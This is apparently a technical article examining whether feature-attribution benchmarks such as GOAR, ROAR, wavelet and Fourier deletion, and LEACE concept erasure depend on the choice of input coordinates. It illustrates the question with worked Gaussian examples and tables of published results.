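The diffusion model must be given the noise level of its input, so Park and colleagues treat the shift as noise. A shift of length r over n pixel values is as large as random noise with a standard deviation of r/√n in each value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a shift of length 5.5 counts as noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1. They find the stage of the diffusion process with that noise level, allowing for how the images are scaled. To account for w, they go 160 stages further, out of 1,000, before denoising. They use a deterministic sampler to avoid changing important parts of the original image.

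### Where the classes meet

On the 64-dimensional Gaussian mixture, GOAR gave better scores to attributions closer to the true direction. The class means are 8 units from the origin on opposite sides. The gradient of each class's own score points away from the other class, so subtracting it moves the classes towards each other. If c is the cosine of the angle between the attribution and the true direction, a shift of length t moves each class mean towards the origin by tc. The means meet when t = 8/c, so attributions closer to the true direction need a shorter shift.

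| λ | Angle from the true direction | Cosine c | Shift at which the means meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 6° | 0.99 | 8.05 |
| 0.5 | 45° | 0.71 | 11.3 |
| 0.25 | 72° | 0.32 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.11 | 72 |

This calculation ignores the repair step and assumes that the random part of each attribution differs from image to image, so that it acts as noise.

Beyond the meeting point, the classes move apart again on swapped sides, so a retrained classifier learns the reversed rule and its accuracy recovers. GOAR counts images that were ever misclassified because ordinary accuracy would not show that the classes had met.

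The cumulative count makes the score depend on which shifts the experimenter tries. With noise of variance 0.3 and the true direction, the best possible accuracy is below 99% only for shifts between about 6.7 and 9.3. An experiment with shifts of 0, 5, 10 and 15 would miss this range and record almost no errors. Trying many shifts raises the count. If ten classifiers were each 90% accurate and made their errors independently, 65% of the images would count as lost. Methods in one experiment share the same shifts, so it is fair to compare them with each other, but not with percentages from another experiment.

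GOAR also needs the attributions of the two classes to point in opposite directions. In the two-point example that Park and colleagues use against ROAR, both images have the same attribution, dx. GOAR would subtract the same vector from both, so the difference between the images would never change. The example works for GOAR only if the second image's attribution is −dx.

With that correction, GOAR can separate the attributions (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), which got the same result from ROAR. The two images coincide after each is shifted 1.12 units along the correct direction, but shifting them along the other direction always leaves them at least 1.34 units apart. If each image is made into a class by adding noise of standard deviation 0.5, the lowest accuracy that shifting can produce is 50% for the correct attribution and 91% for the other. The gap is larger when there is less noise, the condition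 under which ROAR failed.

### Why shifted images need repair

Realistic images occupy a small part of the input space. The data manifold is an idealised surface on which they lie, and its tangent space at an image contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and stay realistic. An attribution vector is the sum of a part in the tangent space and an off-manifold part perpendicular to it.

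The off-manifold part of an attribution can be much longer than the tangent part. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2023), Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues used a generative model to make handwritten digits on a known 10-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space. They divided the length of each attribution's tangent part by the attribution's total length. This fraction averaged 0.31 for the gradient of a standard network and 0.40 for Gradient × Input, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. At 0.31, the off-manifold part has 0.95 of the total length, since the squares of the two fractions add up to one.

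The off-manifold part of an attribution looks like scattered spots to people. When Bordt and colleagues asked which part looked more meaningful, participants chose the tangent part in all 580 comparisons. But a network can still learn to recognise a pattern that people see as noise, especially if real images hardly vary in that direction.

Suppose the two classes have means of 2 and −2 along one tangent direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Along one off-manifold direction they do not differ, and the standard deviation is 0.01. The best possible accuracy is 98%. If we subtract attributions that have the proportions above and point in opposite directions for the two classes, a shift of 0.05 separates the classes by 9.5 standard deviations along the off-manifold direction. The shift has added class information, and a classifier could now label all but about one image in a million correctly.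 A perfect repair would undo the off-manifold change and keep the small movement along the tangent direction.

Park and colleagues tested this by running GOAR without the repair step. Every attribution method then did worse than a random vector, as it had under ROAR and ROAD. A leak would produce this result, because random vectors, like random masks, carry no information about the class. They also found that gradient maps of the networks retrained without repair had grid-like patterns absent from the original network's maps, whereas maps of the networks retrained with repair looked similar to the original ones.

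The ablation shows that GOAR needs some repair, but does not measure how much class information survives the repair. The Gaussian mixture cannot help measure this either, because its noise fills all 64 dimensions, so there is no thin surface for moved data points to leave.

Leakage from ROAR's masks, discussed in the previous section, is a similar problem. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* that the tangent space of natural images rarely aligns with the pixel axes, because nearby pixels vary together. Changing a few pixels alone therefore usually takes an image off the manifold. Their argument concerns an attribution method that changes some pixels before others, but the same geometry applies to blanking pixels. ROAR leaves the unrealistic holes in the image, ROAD is meant to hide them, and GOAR is meant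 to return the whole image to the manifold.

### What the generative model changes

GOAR's result depends on both the shift and what the diffusion model does afterwards. Cai and colleagues object that using a generative model to remove features "loses precise control over the manipulation process" and makes the evaluation less transparent. The generated fill also differs from the attribution's reference value, which they regard as a source of bias. Their main experiments compare variants of ROAR and do not include GOAR, so they do not show how large the effect on GOAR is.

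The Gaussian mixture shows why it can be hard to control how much information GOAR removes. The two classes form tight clusters 16 units apart, with practically no data between them. If GOAR moves an image most of the way to the midpoint, a good diffusion model will move it away again because almost no real data lie there. The image will usually return to the nearer cluster, with its class evidence restored. Park and colleagues wanted to remove information gradually instead of deleting all or none of it, as ROAR does, but here the repair makes the outcome for each image nearly all-or-none again. On photographs, the model might similarly turn a half-erased cat back into a clear cat or into a dog.

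The random control has some value because a random vector of the same length gets the same amount of denoising, so any damage from denoising alone should affect it too. But it does not control for how well different patterns survive denoising. Random vectors and noisy gradients resemble the noise that the diffusion model was trained to remove, while smoother attributions do not. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the model may fail to remove off-manifold patterns that vary slowly across the image. A smooth attribution could therefore lose points because its pattern reveals the label, or gain points because more of its shift survives denoising. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

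Kim and colleagues' own method has a related difficulty. Their proof that it stays on the manifold assumes a generative model that reproduces every real image exactly. They say that trained models are still useful without this property, but do not guarantee that the images lie on the true manifold.

### Results on images and small tables

Park and colleagues compared six attribution methods and a random vector on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The methods were the input gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based variant of SHAP, and DeepLift, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network. They used a small convolutional network for the first two datasets and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

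Under ROAR and ROAD, the curves for the attribution methods were close together, especially on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and all the methods did worse than random. GOAR separated the methods clearly. It also separated them on three small tabular datasets, Iris, Raisin and Wine. There it was compared with ROAR and Eval-X, because ROAD's fill works only for images. Across images and tabular data, the input gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

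The tables are a weak test of the repair step because Iris has only 150 rows and Wine has 178, which is very little data for learning what realistic rows look like.

ROAR can also separate attribution methods on CIFAR-10. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports that accuracy fell to about 30% when its new method chose which half of the pixels to remove, well below the accuracy for the competing methods. This does not prove that the new method is better, because the shape of its masks may have contributed to the drop.

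Clear separation between attribution methods is useful only if the methods are ranked correctly, and GOAR inherently favors gradients. For a small shift of fixed length, no direction lowers the original model's class score faster than the gradient. Retraining and repair weaken this guarantee, but it would be surprising if the gradient did badly in a test of how far an image must move before its class is lost.

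Methods that measure contributions are at a disadvantage if the data contain negative values. Take two independent columns with unit noise and class means of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let the score be x₁ + x₂ for the first class and −x₁ − x₂ for the second. At the second class mean, the gradient of the class's own score is (−1, −1), so Gradient × Input gives (1, 1), meaning that both columns support the class. GOAR subtracts this from (−1, −1) and gets (−2, −2), which supports the class even more strongly. At the first class mean, Gradient × Input also gives (1, 1), so both classes move the same way and the gap between them stays roughly the same. Gradient × Input correctly identifies what supports each class, but a positive contribution does not determine which way to move the input. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can have the same problem wherever a value is below its reference.

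The preference for gradients also conflicts with the order Cai and colleagues expected, with Integrated Gradients first and the plain gradient last. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) suggests why neither order has to be correct in general. It argues that simple gradients often predict the effect of a small input change more reliably than methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which compare the input with references that may be far away. GOAR starts from a similar question, although its shifts can be large.

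The ranking also conflicts with the fractions that Bordt and colleagues measured. The plain gradient had the smallest tangent part of the four methods they tested, on all six datasets. If the repair removes only the off-manifold part, a gradient shift should move a realistic image less far than a Gradient × Input shift of the same length. The gradient could still rank higher if its smaller tangent part points more directly towards another class, or because the repair is imperfect. The published curves do not distinguish these explanations.

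### Agreement with known coefficients

The strongest quantitative evidence for GOAR comes from *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a collection of datasets, models and scoring rules for tabular data. For a logistic regression, OpenXAI uses the model's coefficients as the ground truth. Feature agreement is the fraction of top-ranked features that an attribution shares with the coefficients. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. Rank correlation compares the two full rankings.

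Park and colleagues calculated the correlation between each removal or shift test's results and these scores across attribution methods, using Adult Income, HELOC (home-equity credit records) and OpenXAI's synthetic data. A correlation of 1 would mean that attributions closer to the coefficients always did proportionally better on the test. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Test | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Rank correlation |
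|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | GOAR | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Adult Income | ROAR | −0.75 | −0.37 | −0.77 | −0.84 |
| HELOC | GOAR | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| HELOC | ROAR | −0.63 | −0.41 | −0.68 | −0.80 |
| HELOC | Eval-X | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.46 | −0.26 |
| Synthetic | GOAR | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Synthetic | ROAR | −0.87 | −0.44 | −0.91 | −0.92 |
| Synthetic | Eval-X | −0.24 | −0.78 | −0.15 | −0.09 |

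GOAR's agreement is mostly strong, except for sign agreement on Adult Income. ROAR's correlations are negative for all six of OpenXAI's agreement measures on all three datasets, which Park and colleagues take as a reason to doubt it. A test that could not tell attributions apart would give correlations scattered around zero, so ROAR did distinguish the attributions, but it gave better scores to those further from the coefficients.

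The two-column example shows how this can happen. A classifier with both columns is 92% accurate. The coefficients are equal, so the gradient ranks the columns equally and a removal test deletes either one, which lowers accuracy to 84%. Gradient × Input ranks first whichever column more strongly supports the row's own class. Deleting that column leaves the weaker evidence, and accuracy falls to 71%. The gradient matches the coefficients perfectly, yet Gradient × Input does better under both ROAR and Eval-X. The correlation is negative because the coefficients measure sensitivity, while deletion tests favor attributions that measure contributions.

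Signed ranking could make ROAR's correlations even more negative, as in the rotated mixture. If ROAR received the oppositely signed vectors that GOAR needs, the gradient would remove different columns from the two classes, and the attribution that best matched the coefficients would get the worst score. This effect cannot explain the results for Eval-X, because its evaluator is not trained on those masks.

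Other results from Agarwal and colleagues suggest that working column by column is not the cause. Besides feature agreement, they measured the prediction gap, the change in the original model's output when the test perturbs the columns an attribution ranks highest. The table shows both measures for logistic regression on HELOC.

| Attribution | Feature agreement | Prediction gap (higher is better) |
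|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.039 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near one input. The prediction gap uses the same columns as ROAR, but its results agree with the coefficients. Unlike ROAR, it perturbs values instead of deleting them and keeps the original model instead of retraining it.

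These scores also show that the correlations contain little independent information. On HELOC, the methods fall into one group that matches the coefficients almost perfectly and another that is close to random. If Park and colleagues' scores fall into similar groups, a high correlation mostly reflects that GOAR ranks one group above the other. They compared only six methods and a random control, and with seven values, even unrelated scores would typically have a correlation of about 0.4, positive or negative.

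The ground truth strongly favours gradients. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) explains that the gradient of a logistic regression is its coefficients multiplied by a number that depends on the input, so the two are always perfectly correlated. Integrated Gradients scores 1.000 in OpenXAI, presumably because the software leaves out the multiplication by the displacement from the reference. With that multiplication, it would resemble Gradient × Input. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) criticises OpenXAI for promoting gradient methods and LIME in this way.

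Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) raise another objection in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. OpenXAI uses a single list of coefficients as the correct answer for every row, although the reasons for a prediction can differ between rows. They also show that OpenXAI's agreement scores use only ranks and signs. Any attribution would get the same scores against coefficients (0.99, 0.01) as against (0.99, 0.98), although these vectors point 44° apart. Park and colleagues object to ROAR because it ignores such differences, so agreement with OpenXAI is poor evidence that GOAR measures direction correctly.

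### Is GOAR coordinate-invariant?

The paper's subtitle is "Coordinate-Invariant eXplainable AI Assessment", and Park and colleagues called GOAR a "coordinate-independent metric" in the abstract of their 2023 workshop version, though not in the 2024 abstract. GOAR is independent of rotations if the attribution is the input gradient, because the gradient rotates with the data, the length of the shift stays the same, and the added noise is equally large in every direction. An ideal diffusion model and classifier would also give equivalent results in the new axes, though convolutional networks might not. With Integrated Gradients, GOAR isn't independent even of rotations, because the attribution itself depends on the axes.

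Rescaling changes the result for the gradient too. As in the earlier linear model, recording x₁ in units ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger and its derivative ten times smaller. GOAR subtracts the smaller derivative from the larger value, so the shift in x₁, converted back to the old units, is a hundredth of its original size. One factor of ten comes from the change in the gradient, and the other comes from GOAR treating a derivative as if it were a distance.

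In the original units of the two-column example, the gradient is (1, 1), and a shift of 1.41 makes the classes identical, so the best accuracy falls from 92% to 50%. After rescaling, the gradient is (0.1, 1), and a shift that closes the gap between the classes in x₂ closes only 1% of the gap in x₁. No length of shift then brings the best accuracy below 84%, although the data, the model and the information in the attribution are the same.

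| Change of coordinates | ROAR, with the same masks | GOAR, with the input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the pixels | Respected | Respected |
| Rotate the axes | Not respected | Respected |
| Rescale one pixel about the fill value | Respected | Not respected |
| Add one constant to every pixel | Only if the fill moves too | Respected |

The entries follow from the definitions, assuming ideal networks. GOAR removes the dependence on rotation but introduces a dependence on units. This may be worthwhile for images, because every pixel uses the same brightness scale. In tabular data, units are often arbitrary. Dividing each column by its standard deviation makes the result independent of the original units, but GOAR's score still depends on the experimenter's choice to scale the columns that way.

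Correlated features cause a further difficulty. Suppose the classes differ by 2 in x₁ and not at all in x₂, and the noise in the two features has unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. The best classifier uses x₂ to cancel noise in x₁, which raises its accuracy from 84% to 95%. Its gradient is proportional to (1, −0.8). A GOAR shift along this gradient can lower accuracy only to 68%, while a shift along (1, 0) can lower it to 50%. GOAR therefore gives a better score to an attribution that omits a feature the model uses.

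Some researchers would accept this result. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) defines important features as those related to the class, and criticises the gradient for giving weight to columns like x₂, which are unrelated to the class but help a model cancel noise. GOAR is closer to that definition than to one based on what the model uses. In the original mixture, the noise was the same in every direction, so the gradient was parallel to the difference between the class means, and the experiment could not distinguish the two definitions.

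### Cost and replication

Park and colleagues report that repairing all of CIFAR-10 once takes three to four minutes on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. Repairing it for ten shift lengths for each of seven vectors would take about four hours, on top of the retraining that ROAR also requires. Each kind of data also needs its own diffusion model. Park and colleagues list the computing time as a limitation and call for a method that doesn't use a diffusion model.

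No one appears to have independently replicated GOAR. The work was accepted at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, and the longer paper has had one version, from July 2024. According to that paper, source code will be released on publication, but no public release seems to exist. The appendix includes code for the repair step, but some of its variables are undefined, so anyone repeating the experiments would have to fill in details. Researchers still use and recommend ROAR. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, describes ROAR as one of the more defensible tests because retraining controls for the unfamiliar appearance of damaged inputs.

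## Do other bases or erasure methods remove the dependence?

A removal benchmark depends on coordinates because it removes individual pixels. Some researchers have removed wavelet coefficients or Fourier components rather than pixels. Concept erasure instead uses labelled data to compute the smallest edit that gives all classes the same mean.

### Wavelet coefficients

A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a sum of patterns of different sizes. Each coordinate, or coefficient, measures how strongly one pattern appears at one position, scale and orientation. The four-pixel rotation used earlier is the Haar wavelet transform of a two-by-two image. If pixels 1 and 2 form the top row, y₁ measures overall brightness, y₂ the contrast between top and bottom, y₃ the contrast between left and right, and y₄ the diagonal contrast. On larger images, the transform applies this step to each two-by-two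 block, then repeats it on the resulting grid of brightness values.

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) computes attributions in these coordinates with the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each coefficient. One version follows SmoothGrad, and another follows Integrated Gradients, using an image whose coefficients are all zero as the reference.

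Their deletion test sets coefficients to zero, starting with the highest-scored, and tracks the original model's confidence. Their insertion test starts with all coefficients at zero and restores them in the same order. The result of each test is the area under the confidence curve. The table gives averages over four ImageNet classifiers, each tested on 1,000 images. The last column, μ-Fidelity, is the correlation between the total score of a set of features and the fall in confidence from removing that set.

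| Attribution | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion | μ-Fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, pixels | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad, wavelets | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.386 | 0.213 |
| Integrated Gradients, pixels | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| Integrated Gradients, wavelets | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.373 | 0.171 |
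| Grad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.107 | 0.164 |

Kasmi and colleagues conclude that wavelets are a better basis for attribution than pixels, but the two SmoothGrad scores may differ mostly because the test changed. The Haar transform is a rotation, and an averaged gradient rotates with the data, so both rows should describe the same attribution vector, apart from details such as the treatment of signs. If the pixel methods were tested on pixels, as the definitions imply, the rise from 0.009 to 0.386 comes mostly from testing on wavelet coefficients instead. It would then measure the test's coordinate dependence on real photographs.

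For SmoothGrad, the whole gain is in insertion, and deletion is slightly worse. A few coarse coefficients restore a blurred but recognisable photograph, while a few isolated pixels on a black background do not. Any ranking that restored coarse coefficients first might therefore do well. The image results include neither such a ranking nor a random one as a control.

Changing the representation can also lower the score. On ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds, the SmoothGrad version of WAM scored 0.197 with wavelets and 0.009 with a spectrogram, which shows the energy in each frequency band over time. On recordings of city noise, the wavelet version scored −0.076 and the spectrogram version 0.003. But a spectrogram discards some of the signal, so the two versions differ in more than their axes.

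The interpretation of a wavelet coefficient also depends on the choice of basis. According to Kasmi and colleagues, Haar wavelets emphasise sharp edges and the smoother Daubechies wavelets emphasise textures. Yet they report the same image scores for three wavelet families, 0.422 for insertion and 0.078 for deletion, with agreement to eight decimal places. They explain that the reconstructed image is the same in every family. That is true of the complete image, but deleting one coefficient removes a blocky pattern with Haar wavelets and a smooth one with Daubechies wavelets. The curves should therefore differ at least slightly, so the agreement probably reflects how the scores were computed.

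Completeness does not help in choosing a basis either. Kasmi and colleagues prove that the Integrated Gradients version of WAM is complete, but so is ordinary Integrated Gradients in pixels.

### Fourier components

A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves that each cover the whole picture. Each of these components has a frequency, a magnitude and a phase that determines where its peaks fall. In *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues delete a component by setting its magnitude to zero.

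Liu and colleagues' attribution method, Fast Fourier Correlation, first adjusts the image by gradient descent to lower the network's loss, keeping the network fixed. It then transforms both images and compares them at each frequency, giving higher scores to components that agree more closely. To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues delete components in order, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and measure the original model's relative loss of confidence. The final score is the area under the curve for highest-first deletion minus the area for lowest-first deletion.

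They report better scores than pixel methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Theirs was also the only method for which deleting low-scored features raised the model's confidence. But the comparison again changes both the attribution method and the units being removed. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so deleting a tenth of the components can alter a photograph much more than deleting a tenth of its pixels.

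Liu and colleagues argue that frequencies make removal well defined, because a black pixel still has a value whereas a wave of zero magnitude is absent. But setting a pixel to zero and setting a wave's magnitude to zero are algebraically the same operation. An image is a sum of single-pixel images as well as a sum of waves, and each operation drops one term from the corresponding sum.

Fourier deletion has an advantage when a constant is added to every pixel. The constant changes only the zero-frequency component, which represents average brightness. Deleting any other component therefore has the same effect whether the pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Pixel removal with a fixed fill of zero lacks this property. However, deleting a strong wave can leave ripples across the picture, so the result may still be unlike the training images of a model that has not been retrained.

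### The dependence in a new basis

The four-pixel example shows the advantages and disadvantages of changing the basis. For a two-by-two image, the Haar and Fourier transforms are the same apart from scaling. The table lists how many removals it takes to make two images identical when the attribution equals their difference.

| Difference between the images | In pixels | In Haar or Fourier coefficients | Pixels to remove | Coefficients to remove |
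|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel differs by 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| The top row differs by 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| One pixel differs by 2 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 4 |

The new basis helps when the difference covers the whole image and hurts when it is confined to one pixel. For Fourier components, this trade-off follows from a theorem, a form of the uncertainty principle. The number of pixels in which two images differ, multiplied by the number of Fourier components in which they differ, is at least the number of pixels in the image. If two images of 784 pixels differ in ten pixels, they differ in at least 79 components.

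Fourier deletion fails on a counterpart to the Gaussian mixture of Park and colleagues. Suppose two classes of eight-by-eight images differ only in the mean of one corner pixel, which is 8 in one class and −8 in the other, and every pixel has noise of variance 0.3. Removing that pixel lowers the best possible accuracy to 50%. In the Fourier basis, this difference is spread equally over all 64 components, so the best possible accuracy stays at 96.6% or higher until the last component is removed.

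Wavelets avoid the worst of both cases because their patterns come in many sizes. In an eight-by-eight image, a single-pixel difference affects ten of the 64 Haar coefficients, and a uniform difference affects one. But for any set of perpendicular axes, including wavelets, some difference affects all 64 coefficients equally.

Real images may well be easier to summarise in these bases than in pixels. Liu and colleagues find that 4% of Fourier components are enough for a vision transformer to classify 80% of ImageNet samples correctly. Kasmi and colleagues can set up to 90% of an image's wavelet coefficients to zero without lowering the class score. These results show that a few components can be enough to identify the class, but they don't show that removing those components would erase it. In the original Gaussian mixture, for example, any single pixel is nearly enough to identify the class,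 but removing it has almost no effect.

Fitting the basis to the data can remove the dependence on some changes of coordinates. Principal components, for example, are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. They rotate with the data, so rotation doesn't affect a test that deletes them. Rescaling one pixel still changes the components, and the class difference may still be spread over many of them.

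### Erasing the class difference

Concept erasure edits data so that a classifier can no longer detect a chosen property. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) solves this problem exactly for linear classifiers, which add up the features with fixed weights. The paper uses the method mainly on the internal activations of language models, but it applies to any list of numbers. Here the property to erase is the class.

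They prove that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean. "Better" means a lower average loss under a convex loss function, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor does at least as badly on the actual data as it would if every data point were replaced with its class mean. If the means are equal, the predictor would then give every point the same output, which is a constant guess. Conversely, if zero weights minimise the cross-entropy, its derivative with respect to the weights is zero there, which forces the means to be equal.

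The theorem does not cover accuracy. Suppose one class has the value −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest, while the other has 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both means are zero, but a cut-off at zero classifies 90% of cases correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. In the example above, AUROC is 81%, compared with 50% for chance.

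For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, this gap disappears. Once their means are equal, the two distributions are identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

Many edits can make the means equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the data least. It converts the data to coordinates in which every direction has the same variance, a step called whitening. It then removes the directions in which the features are correlated with the label, and converts back. With two classes, there is only one such direction, and the edit reduces to

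x′ = x − s(x)δ, where s(x) = wᵀ(x − μ)/D².

Here μ is the mean of all the data. As in the earlier accuracy formula, δ is the difference between the class means, w = Σ⁻¹δ is the best classifier's weight vector, and D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. The score s(x) measures how far the image leans towards one class, and the edit moves the image back along δ by that amount.

The size of an edit usually depends on how distance is measured, but Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE's edit has the smallest mean squared size under every inner product, meaning every fixed way of weighting and combining coordinates to measure lengths and angles. An invertible linear change of coordinates only replaces one inner product with another, so applying LEACE before the change gives the same result as applying it after.

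In the two-column example, where GOAR failed after rescaling, the edit gives the same result in either unit. The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with unit noise, so δ = (2, 2) and s(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/4. The row (3, 1) has s = 1 and becomes (1, −1). If we record x₁ in units ten times smaller, the row is (30, 1) and δ is (20, 2), but s is still 1. The edited row is (10, −1), which is (1, −1) in the old units.

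When features are correlated, LEACE moves an input along one direction by an amount that depends on the input's component along another. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the classes differ by 2 in x₁ and do not differ in x₂. LEACE changes only x₁, replacing it with 0.8x₂, the value predicted from x₂. The mean squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for setting x₁ to zero, although both edits make the classes indistinguishable.

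### Erasure as a reference point

LEACE cannot replace an attribution benchmark. It takes no attribution as input, so every attribution method would get the same result. It also needs labels to estimate the class means and applies one rule to the whole dataset.

It can, however, show how large a change is needed to remove the class information. In the 64-dimensional Gaussian mixture, LEACE subtracts each image's average brightness from all its pixels. This moves a typical image by 8.0 units and lowers the best accuracy from nearly 100% to 50%. Setting 63 of the 64 pixels to zero moves it by 9.0 units and leaves the best accuracy at 96.6%. In this case, pixel removal makes a slightly larger change and erases much less class information. The two distances are similar even though LEACE removes only one direction and pixel removal sets 63 pixels to zero.

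In language models, the choice of eraser can greatly change the measured effect of removing a feature. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured how well the model then predicted text. The loss was 0.69 bits per byte both without intervention and after they erased random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier eraser that does not adjust for correlations between features. Both erasers make the class means equal, so the larger effect of SAL suggests that it also damaged other information. An experimenter using only SAL would have overestimated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

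This use of LEACE is limited on photographs, because a neural network can tell classes apart even when their means are equal. Suppose two pixels always match in one class, both bright or both dark, and always differ in the other. If each pixel is bright half the time in both classes, the means are equal, but a network can learn to classify every image correctly by checking whether the two pixels match. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. On photographs, the LEACE edit is therefore a reference only for linear class information.

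### A geometric evaluator

In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) propose a more general test, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), which combines existing perturbation tests in one criterion and scores how well an explanation aligns with the model. They object that current tests ignore the geometry a model has learned and the nonlinear mappings involved. GEF addresses this with differential geometry, the mathematics of lengths and angles on curved surfaces.

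They apply GEF to text, images and tables. The explanations they compare include those written by language models and those from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features. A pixel-removal test could not compare them all, because such explanations need not score each pixel.

Hedström and colleagues describe GEF as general-purpose and free of thresholds, but they do not claim in the abstract that it is independent of input coordinates. Differential geometry alone does not ensure this, because a perturbation test also depends on what it perturbs and how it measures the resulting changes. If a test adds equally large noise to every input, rotating the coordinates does not affect the perturbation, but rescaling them does. Rescaling also affects tests that perturb the weights. If we multiply an input by ten and divide its weights by ten, the model computes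 the same function, but equal noise on those weights now has ten times the effect. The ordinary distance between two gradients changes under rescaling too, and even a rotation can change Integrated Gradients attributions.

*Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) applies the same perturbations to patches, brain regions or recording channels under two measures of distance between subjects. The two measures give importance rankings that agree only in part.

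### Which changes leave each method unaffected

LEACE is unaffected by rescaling because it uses the classifier's weights only to measure class evidence, and the difference between class means only to move the image. Multiplying a coordinate by ten divides its weight by ten and multiplies its mean difference by ten, so the changes cancel. GOAR uses the gradient for both purposes, so its result depends on how the coordinates are scaled.

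Whitening the data first would give GOAR the same invariance. After whitening, any two linear descriptions of the same data differ only by a rotation, which does not change GOAR's result when the attribution is the input gradient. In the Gaussian model, the whitened gradient also points along the difference between the class means. GOAR could then lower the best accuracy in the correlated example to 50% instead of 68%. Whitening could be impractical for photographs, because it magnifies directions in which the images hardly vary. It would not make ROAR invariant, since ROAR's result would still depend on the choice of rotation.

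The table assumes ideal networks, an invertible covariance matrix and, for the removal tests, fixed masks. Rescaling stretches each coordinate about its fill value by its own factor. The experimenter recomputes wavelets, Fourier components, principal components and whitening after each change. The entries follow from the definitions.

| Method | Reordering | Rescaling | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
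|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR, fixed fill | Unaffected | Unaffected | Can change | Can change |
| ROAD | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Eval-X | Unaffected | Unaffected | Can change | Can change |
| Wavelet or Fourier deletion | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Principal-component deletion | Unaffected | Can change | Unaffected | Can change |
| GOAR with the input gradient | Unaffected | Can change | Unaffected | Can change |
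| GOAR with the input gradient, after whitening | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| LEACE | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

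## Is a ranking of pixels the right thing to test?

A test that gives the same result in every coordinate system is an improvement only for questions that aren't about the coordinates, and many questions about models are about them.

### The case for pixels

People who use explanations mostly ask about parts of an image or columns of a table. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a radiologist who would probably trust a cancer diagnosis if the model had relied on tissue they also consider cancerous. They also describe a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions. Rotating the axes of the hiring table would replace the sex column with mixtures the regulator isn't asking about, such as 0.6 × sex + 0.8 × experience.

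People also act on columns one at a time. A hospital might decide to stop ordering a blood test, and deleting the blood test's column imitates that decision. Deleting a weighted sum of blood pressure and age doesn't imitate a decision the hospital could make, because it can't stop measuring the sum while it still records both.

Attributions also depend on the axes. Each score belongs to one feature, so changing the features changes what the scores describe. In the four-pixel example, four removals are needed in pixel axes and one in rotated axes. Both counts are correct, since the first is how many pixels must be removed and the second is how many rotated coordinates must be removed. On this view, the dependence on coordinates is part of the question and not an error in the test.

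Park and colleagues largely accept this. They consider pixel removal acceptable when the aim is to rank an image's pixels rather than to find meaningful feature vectors. They add that removal still can't distinguish attributions that differ only on the relevant coordinates. That caveat matters for their noise-free example, where the attributions (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) rank the pixels differently, but not for their Gaussian mixture, where no ranking is better than another.

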